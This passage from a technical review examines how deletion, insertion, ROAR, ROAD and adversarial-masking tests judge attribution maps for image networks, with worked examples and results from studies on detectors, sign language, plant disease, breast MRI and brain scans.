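Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with the random map. Twelve passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. The blob and the edge map, which are not attribution methods, failed on both sets, so 12 of the 15 attribution methods passed on the edited photographs. The three that failed were all variants of Grad-CAM, and they showed no advantage on the generated photographs either. The blob did worse than random on the generated photographs, which makes sense if the traces of generation are spread over the whole frame.

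This run resampled single photographs rather than scenes, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The result for the edited photographs looks robust to that. Even if resampling scenes widened every interval by 64 per cent, all 12 would stay above zero, although the weakest only just would. The maps' margin over the blob is less certain, because the two weakest of the 12 maps had advantages over random of 0.045 and 0.051, compared with an estimated 0.037 for the blob.

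The test also distinguishes maps that highlight patches affecting the output from maps that only overlap the edited area. The blob scored 0.462 for overlap and occlusion only 0.256, yet removing patches in occlusion's order changed the detector's score, while removing them in the blob's order did not clearly change it. RISE's map had no positive scores on 195 of the 200 edited photographs, so a figure showing only positive evidence would have been blank. Its ranking of the patches still had the largest advantage.

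The results were very different for an earlier detector, which had learned to rely on traces of file compression and classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. On the edited photographs, no map beat the random one. On generated photographs, two of 13 did, about as many as chance would produce over the 26 comparisons. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that whether maps can be ranked depends on the detector, because there is little to explain when the output is almost always the same.

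That seems right, but the failure to beat random on the earlier detector is also weak evidence against the maps. Occlusion's interval for the edited photographs ran from −0.57 to 0.23, about ten times as wide as its interval for the selected detector. Having half as many photographs explains only a small part of that difference. With an interval this wide, the test could not have detected an advantage of 0.18, like the one on the selected detector. As Kuturin and colleagues say, an interval that includes zero does not show that a map is empty.

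They used only blur as the replacement on the selected detector, and they also made their occlusion maps by blurring. On the earlier detector, they also tried replacing patches with the average colour. The advantage of one map based on image regions was −0.76 with blur and 2.36 with the average colour. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the interval for the second ran from −0.15 to 6.56. The comparison is a reason to test more than one replacement, but it is too noisy to show which maps would do better with a different one.

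### Hands and leaves

Two studies applied the deletion and insertion tests to small networks of nearly identical design and got conflicting results. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a network to recognise 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained one to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, mostly from photographs of leaves. Each study compared Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ with a random order on 200 images.

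| | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs, random order | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Plants, the two maps | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.932 and 0.925 |
| Plants, random order | 0.225 | 0.902 |

For the hand signs, the maps beat a random order by a wide margin on both tests. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network relies on the highlighted region as evidence. But random order was their only control. The hand is a compact object against an irrelevant background, so a hand detector built without any information about this network would probably have beaten a random order too, and a centred blob might have as well.

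For the plants, removing the highlighted pixels first lowered the output more slowly than removing pixels at random. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so removing a compact region leaves most of the diseased texture in place. For such images, they therefore consider it more informative to use insertion and to measure how much confidence the network loses when given only the highlighted region.

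Spread-out evidence can explain why the maps did no better than a random order, but it does not by itself explain why they did worse. If the evidence were spread evenly and each part contributed separately, every order of removal would give the same curve, so something else must have made random removal more damaging or the highlighted region less important than the rest.

The replacement for hidden pixels is a likely cause of the conflict. If both tests had used the same replacement, a random order would have got the same area on each, but it got 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion. The replacements must therefore have differed, most likely a constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion, as in the original protocol. In that case, the tests differed in their replacement as well as in whether they removed or kept evidence, and both differences could have contributed to the conflict.

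Removing pixels in random order also scatters the deletions over the whole image, whereas following a Grad-CAM map removes large connected areas. Scattered pixels of a constant colour resemble noise, and Mandal and colleagues had found that added noise reduced their network's accuracy from about 99.6 per cent to 67 per cent at the third of five levels and to 20 per cent at the fifth. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent through four levels of blur. The random order may therefore have done well on deletion because it made the images look unnatural, without removing any more evidence of disease. Testing a random map made of patches as large as those on the Grad-CAM grid would help to check this explanation.

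In the insertion test, the maps beat the random order by only 0.030 and 0.023, compared with 0.283 for Grad-CAM on the hand signs. A random selection of pixels was therefore nearly as good as the highlighted region, which Mandal and colleagues say is sufficient to support the decision.

### Choosing a test after seeing the result

Mandal and colleagues state before their results that a more faithful map has a lower deletion area and a higher insertion area. They argue that deletion is the less informative test only after its results did not favour the maps. The sign-language paper, which shares two authors with theirs, cites the deletion result in its summary as confirmation. To their credit, Mandal and colleagues report the unfavourable numbers in full and repeat them in their discussion. Their explanation may be correct, but the insertion result carries less weight than it would have if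 they had chosen that test beforehand.

Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will favour a map, even if the map is no better than random. If each test has an even chance of favouring such a map and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of two tests favours it is 75 per cent. Two tests with three replacements each give six combinations, which raises the chance to 1 − (½)⁶, or about 98 per cent. Real tests overlap, so the true figures are lower, but the bias is still in the map's favour.

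Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much such choices affect which attribution method scores best. They compared the deletion areas of the gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and a version of SHAP under 18 combinations of common settings: three step sizes, three replacements, and rescaled or unrescaled scores. On handwritten digits, where a lower score is better, replacing pixels with uniform noise gave 20.2 for the gradient, 23.9 for SHAP and 25.2 for relevance propagation. Replacing them with blur gave 23.0, 24.9 and 19.3, which moved relevance propagation from last to first. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing the settings, but on ImageNet photographs the gradient ranked first even when they searched for settings that favoured the other two.

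Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking attribution methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Under the default settings, the gradient ranked first on three of the four datasets, but it came last in the average over all settings. Relevance propagation and SHAP were almost tied, at 0.29 and 0.31 on a scale where lower is better, and the ranks varied so much between settings that the difference means little. Averaging makes it harder to select a flattering result, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and they acknowledge that a poor choice could make the problem worse.

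Researchers sometimes have good reason to change a test after seeing a result, since the result can expose a fault in the test. They should then use the new argument to make a prediction and check it on new images. If compact removals do little damage because disease covers the whole leaf, then removing other compact patches of leaf should also do little damage. If removing the highlighted patch does more damage than removing those, the map has identified something. Without such a check, the fair summary of the plant study is that one test slightly favoured the maps and the other went against them.

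### What it means to beat the controls

A successful removal test shows that replacing what the map ranks highest changes the output more than replacing what the controls rank highest, for the network and images tested. This is direct evidence that the output depends on what was replaced, which a plausible-looking map or an average of such maps cannot provide. The result applies only to the replacement used, and the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data.

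A map can beat the controls without reflecting what the network learned for its task. Kuturin and colleagues' detector consists of a fixed, general-purpose image encoder and a small classifier trained to tell generated photographs from real ones. Attention rollout computes its maps from the encoder alone, so they would be the same if the classifier's weights were random. Yet attention rollout had the third-largest advantage on both sets of photographs. Presumably, the encoder's attention picks out prominent parts of a picture, and removing those parts affects many classifiers.

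Passing the test also doesn't show that the highlighted feature is evidence for the class. In the worked suppressor example, replacing the suppressor X₂ with zero changes the classifier's output from −0.91 to 0.3 and reverses the decision, while replacing X₁ with zero only changes the output to −1.21. A map that ranks X₂ first therefore passes, even though X₂ is unrelated to the class. This is the correct result if the test is meant to measure how much the output depends on each feature.

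For images, the main limitation of a deletion test is that it can show which region matters without showing which of the region's properties the network uses. The network that adds up brightness would pass the test perfectly on the scan with the white cross. Blackening two of the five highlighted pixels changes the diagnosis, and blackening other pixels has no effect. But each blackened pixel both removes brightness and damages the cross, so the curve would look much the same for a network that recognised crosses.

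## Why a removal test can give the wrong answer

Covering part of an image replaces the original pixels with others. If the network's output falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the unfamiliar replacement pixels. An unchanged output is ambiguous too, because the replacement may have preserved the evidence, or the network may have other evidence for the same answer.

### A black patch is also a signal

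In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested four replacements for removed image patches on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The first two were black and white, set ten standard deviations below and above the mean intensity, outside the range of any test scan. The third was the lowest intensity in the scan. For the fourth, attention masking, they excluded the removed patches from the transformer's attention weights instead of filling them in.

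The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better). Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients of the class score. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over the grid.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
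| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Black patches lowered the network's confidence so quickly that their position hardly mattered. Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage was 0.176. A researcher who used only black patches would have concluded that none of these maps was better than chance.

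Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the evidence for the two best methods is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout change places between columns, though their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The replacement mainly changed how much the maps differed from a random order.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, replaced entire photographs with fillers such as a uniform colour or noise and found that, with most fillers, the network still confidently predicted some class. A deletion curve ends with a fully replaced image and an insertion curve starts with one, so the scores at those points can depend on how the network responds to the filler.

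### The best map depends on the replacement

The replacement affects the ranking of maps even for a linear model. If a feature has weight wᵢ, changing its value from xᵢ to rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

A removal test replaces features with a fixed value and measures how much the output falls, so the ranking that scores best depends on that value. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.6, 0.9), where 0 is black and 1 is white. Replacing a feature with black lowers the output by 1.8 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, so the best-scoring map ranks x₁ first. Replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the output by 0.3 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, so the best-scoring map ranks x₂ first.

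The ranking that a deletion test favours can depend on how the test changes the features. Picard and colleagues proved that when removed features are set to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score on a linear model, because they rank features by weight times value, wᵢxᵢ. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the expected change depends only on the weight, and they conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best. Their proof has the order backwards, because adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the most negative weights should go first. But the best order still depends only on the weights.

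Trained networks behaved similarly. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 photographs and 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much between replacements that the researchers consider the test unreliable for comparing methods. The ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer.

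The insertion test gave a much more stable ranking of methods on ResNet50, but it did so because its score came mostly from unusual images. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on the nearest ordinary image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary. Insertion starts with a fully replaced image, so a map scores well if it quickly returns the network's activity to normal. A method can consistently rank high on this task without being good at identifying the evidence the network used for the original image.

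Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent ranking of attribution methods. When Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 replacements, the ranking still depended on the replacement.

### Realistic replacements can leave the evidence in place

A replacement should remove information without making the image unnatural, and these aims conflict. Among the fixed replacements that Picard and colleagues tried, those that removed the most information also took the image furthest from the training data.

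Using a generative model to fill in a realistic background avoids the unnatural patch but can defeat the purpose of the test. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, so a correct map ranks the snow first. The deletion test removes the snow, but the generative model fills the gap with new snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The network's output doesn't change, so the correct map fails the test. A map that wrongly highlights the dog also fails, because the generative model replaces the dog with more snow, which adds evidence for "husky".

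Picard and colleagues instead search for a replacement image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This image gave a better compromise than the fixed replacements. But each network needs its own image, so comparing networks would involve different replacements, and the search may not find the best image for a given network.

### Remove and retrain

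Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019, known as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Its purpose is to make the altered images familiar to the network:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked fraction of each image with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare the result with that for a random ranking.

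If accuracy falls, the unfamiliar look of the patches is a less likely cause, since the new network was trained on them. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Hooker's team found that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking.

ROAR's main weakness is that it tests what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. In the earlier three-feature example, the classifier uses X₁ and ignores its exact copy, X₃, so a correct map ranks X₁ above X₃. But if we remove X₁ and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use X₃, and its accuracy stays at about 97 per cent. We might conclude that X₁ was unimportant, although shuffling X₁ reduces the original classifier's accuracy to chance. ROAR also requires training a new network for each combination of attribution method and fraction of pixels removed.

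The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. Suppose a map highlights the strokes of handwritten digits, and we replace every highlighted pixel with grey. A network can still learn to read the digit from the shape of the grey area, so its accuracy stays high even though the map marked the right pixels.

### Filling gaps from their surroundings

Yao Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD in 2022 to make the gap hard to see. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, adds a little noise, and doesn't retrain the network. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, describe a version that averages the eight surrounding values, weighting each direct neighbour by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves for all of them together.

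Filling in removed pixels from their surroundings may restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Suppose a row of four pixels has values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and we remove the middle two. If each missing pixel must equal the mean of its two neighbours, the method fills in 4 and 6, exactly the values we removed. If the row had been 2, 9, 9 and 8, the method would also fill in 4 and 6, which removes the bright spot. Interpolation therefore erases isolated details better than gradual changes. Adding noise only partly hides the gradual changes, so a network that relies on them may keep its prediction.

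### Adversarial values as replacements

Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a network fail, and Hsieh and colleagues use this in a method they call adversarial information masking, or AIM. The method changes the original input in ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error, and no value can move by more than a limit ε. The researchers choose ε so that replacing every value reduces accuracy to about chance. To remove only some features, they replace those features with their altered values and leave the rest of the input unchanged.

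They compared AIM with replacing removed features with zeros and with their own extension of ROAD, using images, sound and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. For each map, they measured accuracy after removing the highest-ranked features and after removing the lowest-ranked ones. A map scores better when the gap between these two accuracies is larger, and a random map should have no gap.

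| Random map: mean gap | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Sound spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG, time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |

Hsieh and colleagues interpret a large gap for a random map as a sign that the replacement is biased. AIM does well on this measure, but a small gap does not establish that a replacement is good. A reversed random order is still random, so the gap should average zero with any replacement, however bad. A nonzero gap could mean that the researchers used too few random orders or that their procedure treats the top and bottom of the ranking differently.

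Replacing removed image features with zeros gave a gap of almost exactly zero for random maps, yet it produced contradictory rankings of the attribution methods. Hsieh and colleagues ranked the methods by the effect of removing the top features, then by the effect of removing the bottom features, and correlated the two rankings. On ImageNet photographs, the correlations for three networks were between −0.62 and −0.31 with zeros, so methods that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.61 with AIM and between 0.76 and 0.82 with interpolation. Across all the data, AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency does not prove a lack of bias, since interpolation can give consistent rankings by leaving useful information in the input.

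AIM also favours maps of absolute gradients over maps of signed gradients. It moves each selected value by up to ε in whichever direction increases the error. For a small change, this raises the error by about ε|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient of the error with respect to that feature. If two features have gradients of 3 and −3, changing either one raises the error by about 3ε. A map of absolute gradients ranks both at the top, but a map of signed gradients puts them at opposite ends, so changing its top features raises the error about as much as changing its bottom features.

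This probably explains a reversal on sound spectrograms. With interpolation, the signed gradient had the largest gap of all the methods, at 0.657, compared with 0.367 for the absolute gradient. With AIM, the signed gradient's gap was 0.003, hardly different from a random map's, while the absolute gradient's was 0.427. The advantage does not determine the result of every comparison. On images, where every map used absolute values, Grad-CAM's gap with AIM was 0.533, compared with 0.362 for the gradient.

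An adversarial change can be small enough that a person can still see the original evidence. AIM measures how much damage an attacker could do by slightly changing the highlighted features. This is closer to measuring sensitivity than dependence over realistic changes, so AIM complements the other tests instead of replacing them.

### Class-specific maps and partial curves

The results of the breast MRI study also depended on whether the Grad-CAM maps were specific to one class. A plain attention map is the same for every class, so a deletion test that tracks the score for one class favors Grad-CAM maps made for that class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class would not cancel. With attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512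 of a random order. Lower is better, so attention from the last layer, at 0.407, did worse than the class-specific Grad-CAM but better than the averaged version.

How much of the deletion curve is measured matters because people mostly look at the brightest part of a map. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored the same over the whole curve. Over the first 30 per cent, gradient attention rollout scored slightly better, at 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM, although the intervals overlap.

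The network was only 57 per cent accurate, and the test set contained just 116 scans. The methods may rank differently on a more accurate network. The comparison is still valid, because a map can correctly describe a network that makes mistakes. Attention masking also works only on transformers, and missing patches may make a scan unlike the complete scans the network was trained on.

### Features that can stand in for each other

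Redundancy would be a problem even with a perfect replacement for the removed feature. For example, the function f = max(a, b) returns the larger of two features. At a = b = 1, with a reference input of zero, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still present. Removing both lowers it to 0. The table compares this function with three others that have the same output at (1, 1).

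| Function | Fall without a | Fall without b | Fall without both | Shapley values for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| constant 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |

Removing *a* does not change the output of the first three functions, although only the second and third ignore it. Shapley values correctly give *a* some credit in max(*a*, *b*), but they give it the same credit in min(*a*, *b*), where both features are needed. They therefore cannot distinguish features that can replace each other from features that must work together.

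The notation for Shapley values makes clear why a null result is so weak. If v(T) is again the output with only the features in T present, and N is the full set of n features, removing feature i from the intact input measures

v(N) − v(N without i)

This is the contribution of i when every other feature is present. To establish that i never matters between this input and the reference input, we would need

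v(T with i) = v(T)

for every set T that leaves out i. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, and a single ablation checks one of them. For a in max(a, b), the contribution is 0 when b is present and 1 when b is absent.

Redundancy can also make a good map fail a deletion test. If an X-ray shows two lesions and either is enough for the diagnosis, removing one may have no more effect than removing a patch of background. The output falls only after both are removed.

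Group ablation, which removes several features together, can show that a group contains something the network needs, but not which members matter. Removing both a and b lowers the output by 1 whether the network computes max(a, b) or just b, so we also need to remove b by itself to distinguish the two. Testing every group is rarely possible, since an image divided into a 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of patches. Researchers usually have to group features that are likely to carry the same information, such as all the copies of a watermark.

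A sufficiency test can find features that ablation misses. If an image contains ten interchangeable features, removing any nine of them leaves the output unchanged, but keeping only one shows that it is enough to produce the output. However, this test replaces almost the whole input, and unnatural images cause the most trouble when so much is replaced.

A feature can also be sufficient on its own without determining the output for the intact image. If a network computes max(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9, keeping only b gives an output of 0.9. But when a is present, the output equals a, and small changes to b have no effect. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give the scores (1, 0), while Shapley values give (0.55, 0.45) because they also count the output b produces when a is removed.

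### The same output by another route

A removal test records only a network's inputs and outputs. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked whether a network that makes the original prediction from an altered image does so through the same internal computation. They call it pathway rerouting when the computation differs.

To produce an extreme case, they optimised maps directly for the insertion test. Their program adjusts five masks, each inside the next, to maximise the network's score for the class when it sees only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the image. The map is the average of the masks. On ImageNet photographs, these maps achieved insertion scores of 0.729 on the network VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing methods. Yet the optimised maps were scattered specks, and their deletion scores were worse than those of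 every other method.

Zhang and McMillan then applied the same procedure to an all-black image, requesting each of the other ImageNet classes. The program could only blend the black with a uniform replacement colour. Six networks assigned the altered image to the requested class in 93 to 100 per cent of trials. The image contained no object, so the pattern of replacement must have created the evidence for the requested class.

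They also tested whether the maps' high scores on real photographs depended on the internal features behind the original prediction:

1. Run the network on the intact photograph and record the probability of its predicted class.
2. In the last block of feature maps, set whole feature maps to zero one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the probability most. Stop when the probability has fallen to half its original value.
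3. Repeat the insertion test with the same feature maps set to zero.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the original one.

The ratio is low if the insertion score depends on the feature maps that supported the original prediction. In the main comparison, existing methods had ratios between 0.36 and 0.46, while the optimised attribution maps had ratios of 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50. Setting the same number of randomly chosen feature maps to zero left nearly all of the score intact for every method, so the number removed doesn't explain the difference. The optimised maps led the network to predict the class mainly through feature maps that had contributed less to the original prediction.

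A general change in the internal activity would be weaker evidence. On VGG16, integrated gradients moved the direction of the internal activity further from the original than the optimised maps did (cosine similarity of 0.26 versus 0.34). But the ratio for integrated gradients was only 0.36, so their remaining score still depended on the original feature maps.

Zhang and McMillan reduced the rerouting by blocking any optimisation step that would push internal activity away from its value on the intact image. The strictest version lowered the ratio to 0.36 on VGG16 and 0.42 on ResNet50, and it almost never produced the requested class from a black image. Its insertion scores were also lower, at 0.512 and 0.590. A less strict version had a fairly ordinary ratio of 0.42 on VGG16 but still produced the requested class from black in 95 per cent of trials, so the black-image test can reveal a problem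 that the ratio does not.

These experiments show that a high insertion score does not guarantee that a map reflects the original computation, but not that ordinary maps, which nobody has optimised for the test, cause much rerouting. The ratio has no natural threshold, and a similar test that masked a transformer's patches instead of feature maps did not separate the optimised maps from those of two existing methods. Zhang and McMillan did not test replacements such as ROAD's, which might leave less room for rerouting.

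### When the rest of the network compensates

Researchers can also ablate parts of the network itself, which avoids unnatural images but raises the problem of redundancy again. Later parts may also respond to the ablation. Suppose component A outputs 1, a later component B outputs 1 − A, and the network adds the two. In the intact network, A supplies 1 and B supplies 0. If we remove A, B rises to 1 and the total does not change, even though A supplied all of it before. Removing A while holding B at its original value would lower the total to 0 and reveal A's direct contribution.

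*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports signs of such an effect in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that turns noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a text prompt. The researchers approximated parts of the network with large sets of mostly inactive units, which they treat as internal features. One of these features responds to red areas in the picture. The model tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white ones, so the researchers suppressed this feature and counted how often the object took the requested colour, using eight prompts with 30 pictures each.

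| Internal features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and three that often occur with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Mazur and colleagues explain that other internal features, tied to words such as "stop sign", keep pushing the red feature's activity back up. The results fit this explanation. They also show that the choice of group matters, because adding the three most active features helped much less than adding three from the graph. But the intervention was much stronger than an ordinary ablation. It multiplied each internal feature's activity by −80, which reverses and greatly amplifies the feature's effect, so the percentages do not measure what would happen if the features were absent.

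In another experiment, an internal feature that responds to the word "dog" appeared to inhibit the features for cats. Reversing this feature never turned a dog into a cat in 36 pictures. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat, while doing both produced 13. The intervention strengths differed between these conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate each intervention's contribution. It still illustrates how an intervention with no visible effect by itself can matter in combination with another.

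A removal test can also find no effect because it intervenes at the wrong time. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two of the four steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of pictures. The same intervention in the last two steps never removed it. An experiment limited to the late steps would have suggested that the model did not use those features.

### Checking attribution graphs by ablation

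Mazur and colleagues chose features using attribution graphs, which are attribution maps for the inside of a network. An attribution graph divides the input to one internal feature into contributions from earlier internal features, the picture, the prompt and an error term for whatever the approximation misses. Before the program discards the small contributions, they add up exactly to that input. The sum is exact because the researchers hold the attention weights and the set of active internal features fixed when they calculate the contributions. In the real network, an ablation can change both.

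The researchers therefore checked 86 graphs against the original model. In each graph, they took the 30 most influential internal features, removed them one at a time at a single position, and measured the change in each of the other 29. They compared the size of each change with the influence the graph predicted. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for graphs that explained a feature of the picture and 0.56 for graphs that explained a feature of the text, where 1 is perfect agreement. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

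These correlations are well above zero, so the graphs contain information about the effects of ablation. But the correlations are too low to predict individual effects reliably, since pairs with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in the measured change. The comparison also used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graphs correctly showed which features support one another and which suppress one another. For the picture features, error terms made up about 30 per cent of the total that the graphs were meant to explain.

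Mazur and colleagues had chosen the 86 graphs for their case studies, so the results may not represent the model as a whole. An ablation result that conflicts with a graph also does not always mean the graph is wrong. If two earlier features can each activate a later one, removing only one may have no effect, even though both contribute in the intact network. Removing both at once would help distinguish redundancy from an error in the graph.

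## Checking maps where the features in use are known or measured

A deletion test uses the map to choose what to remove, so it gives no independent answer to compare the map with. Researchers can instead build a task whose useful information lies in a known place, train a network on it and check whether the maps highlight that place. They can also choose a region of the input without using the map, such as an organ outlined by a doctor, and measure how much an existing network's output changes when they replace that region.

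### Building the answer into the task

When a task is built so that the correct map is known, more certainty about that map usually means a less realistic system. One test in *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the neural network with a formula that returns the share of an object's pixels that are visible, so the correct map is the object by definition. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) keeps a network but sends the two halves of each image through separate branches, one of which cannot affect the prediction. Any score on the half sent through that branch is an error, and a map that spread its scores evenly would get 0.5. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) lays geometric shapes over crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. The background does not predict the shape, so the paper counts scores on the background as errors. This assumes that the network does not use the background, but it might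 do so to separate the shape from its surroundings.

Nys Tjade Siegel and colleagues wanted to work with real, unaltered brain scans, so they changed the quantity to be predicted instead. For *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, they used scans of about 45,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The Biobank also supplies measurements of each brain, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the thickness of a fold of the cortex. These measurements are unsuitable as they stand because they vary together. A network could estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and nobody could then tell whether a map that highlighted the ventricles was right. The researchers therefore corrected each target:

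1. Choose a measurement, such as the volume of the left hippocampus.
2. Collect many other measurements of the same brains (99 for deep structures, 444 for the cortex), leaving out those related to the target.
3. Find the main patterns in which these measurements vary together.
4. Subtract the part of the target that these patterns predict, and train the network to predict the remainder.

They chose the number of patterns by eye, from pictures showing where in the brain the remainder correlated with scan brightness. The number ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for one area of cortex.

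To check the correction, they blanked out the target region and trained new networks on the altered scans. With whole scans, the networks explained 27 to 88 per cent of the variance in the ten targets. With the region blanked out, the new networks explained at most 4 per cent for nine of the ten. For the brain stem, the figure fell only from 77 to 31 per cent, so other parts of the scan still carried information about it. The paper gives the margin blanked around each region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the check shows that the information lies in or near the region.

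A more important gap is that the check can miss suppressors. Suppose the volume of the hippocampus is v = g + l, where g depends on overall brain size and l is the local remainder that the network must predict. Suppose also that g and l are independent and have equal variance, and that g can be inferred from the rest of the brain. The hippocampus alone then explains 50 per cent of the variance in l, and the rest of the brain alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because the network can compute v − g. Blanking the hippocampus would reduce performance to zero even though the network also uses the rest of the brain.

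Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that suppressors could produce scores outside the target region, but argue that maps in medicine should prioritize regions directly related to the target. Doctors may want such maps, but a score outside the region is not always wrong about which features the network uses.

### How the methods scored on single regions

The researchers ranked 101 brain regions by their scores on each map and counted a hit if the target was among the top three. A random ranking would score a hit about 3 per cent of the time. They also counted a false alarm if a place more than 2 cm from the target scored higher than nearly everything in and around the target. The table gives the results for eight targets. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, and the range for relevance propagation covers four common combinations of rules.

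| Target | Grad-CAM, hits | SmoothGrad, hits | Relevance propagation, false alarms | SmoothGrad, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
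| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM's coarse grid does not fully explain its misses. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid raised hits for the hippocampus to 65 per cent, but hits for the caudate fell to 8 per cent and the putamen still had none. Relevance propagation often highlighted the ventricles and the brain stem, which contrast sharply with their surroundings. All four combinations used the z⁺ rule or a close relative in the convolutional layers, and such rules can lose much of what the later layers compute. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to the most basic form of relevance propagation, did well. The problem therefore seems to be the rules that people developed for photographs, not relevance propagation as a whole.

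If the network used the ventricles as a suppressor, relevance propagation would have been right to highlight them. But SmoothGrad's maps should then have highlighted them too, because SmoothGrad averages gradients, and gradients give suppressors their full weight. Its maps seldom highlighted anything far from the target. A fault in relevance propagation is therefore more likely, although a correction spread thinly over the whole brain would be hard to see on a SmoothGrad map. Altering the ventricles in the input and measuring the change in the trained network's prediction would test this directly.

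### Targets spread over several regions

Many diseases affect several parts of the brain, so Siegel and colleagues also invented two diseases. A person has the first if the corrected area of the gyrus rectus, a strip of cortex, is in the top 40 per cent and the corrected volume of the caudate is in the bottom 40 per cent. They left out anyone near the middle on either measurement. The networks were 83 and 80 per cent accurate, but a network that labelled everyone healthy would have been about 75 per cent accurate, because about 75 per cent of the people were healthy by these definitions.

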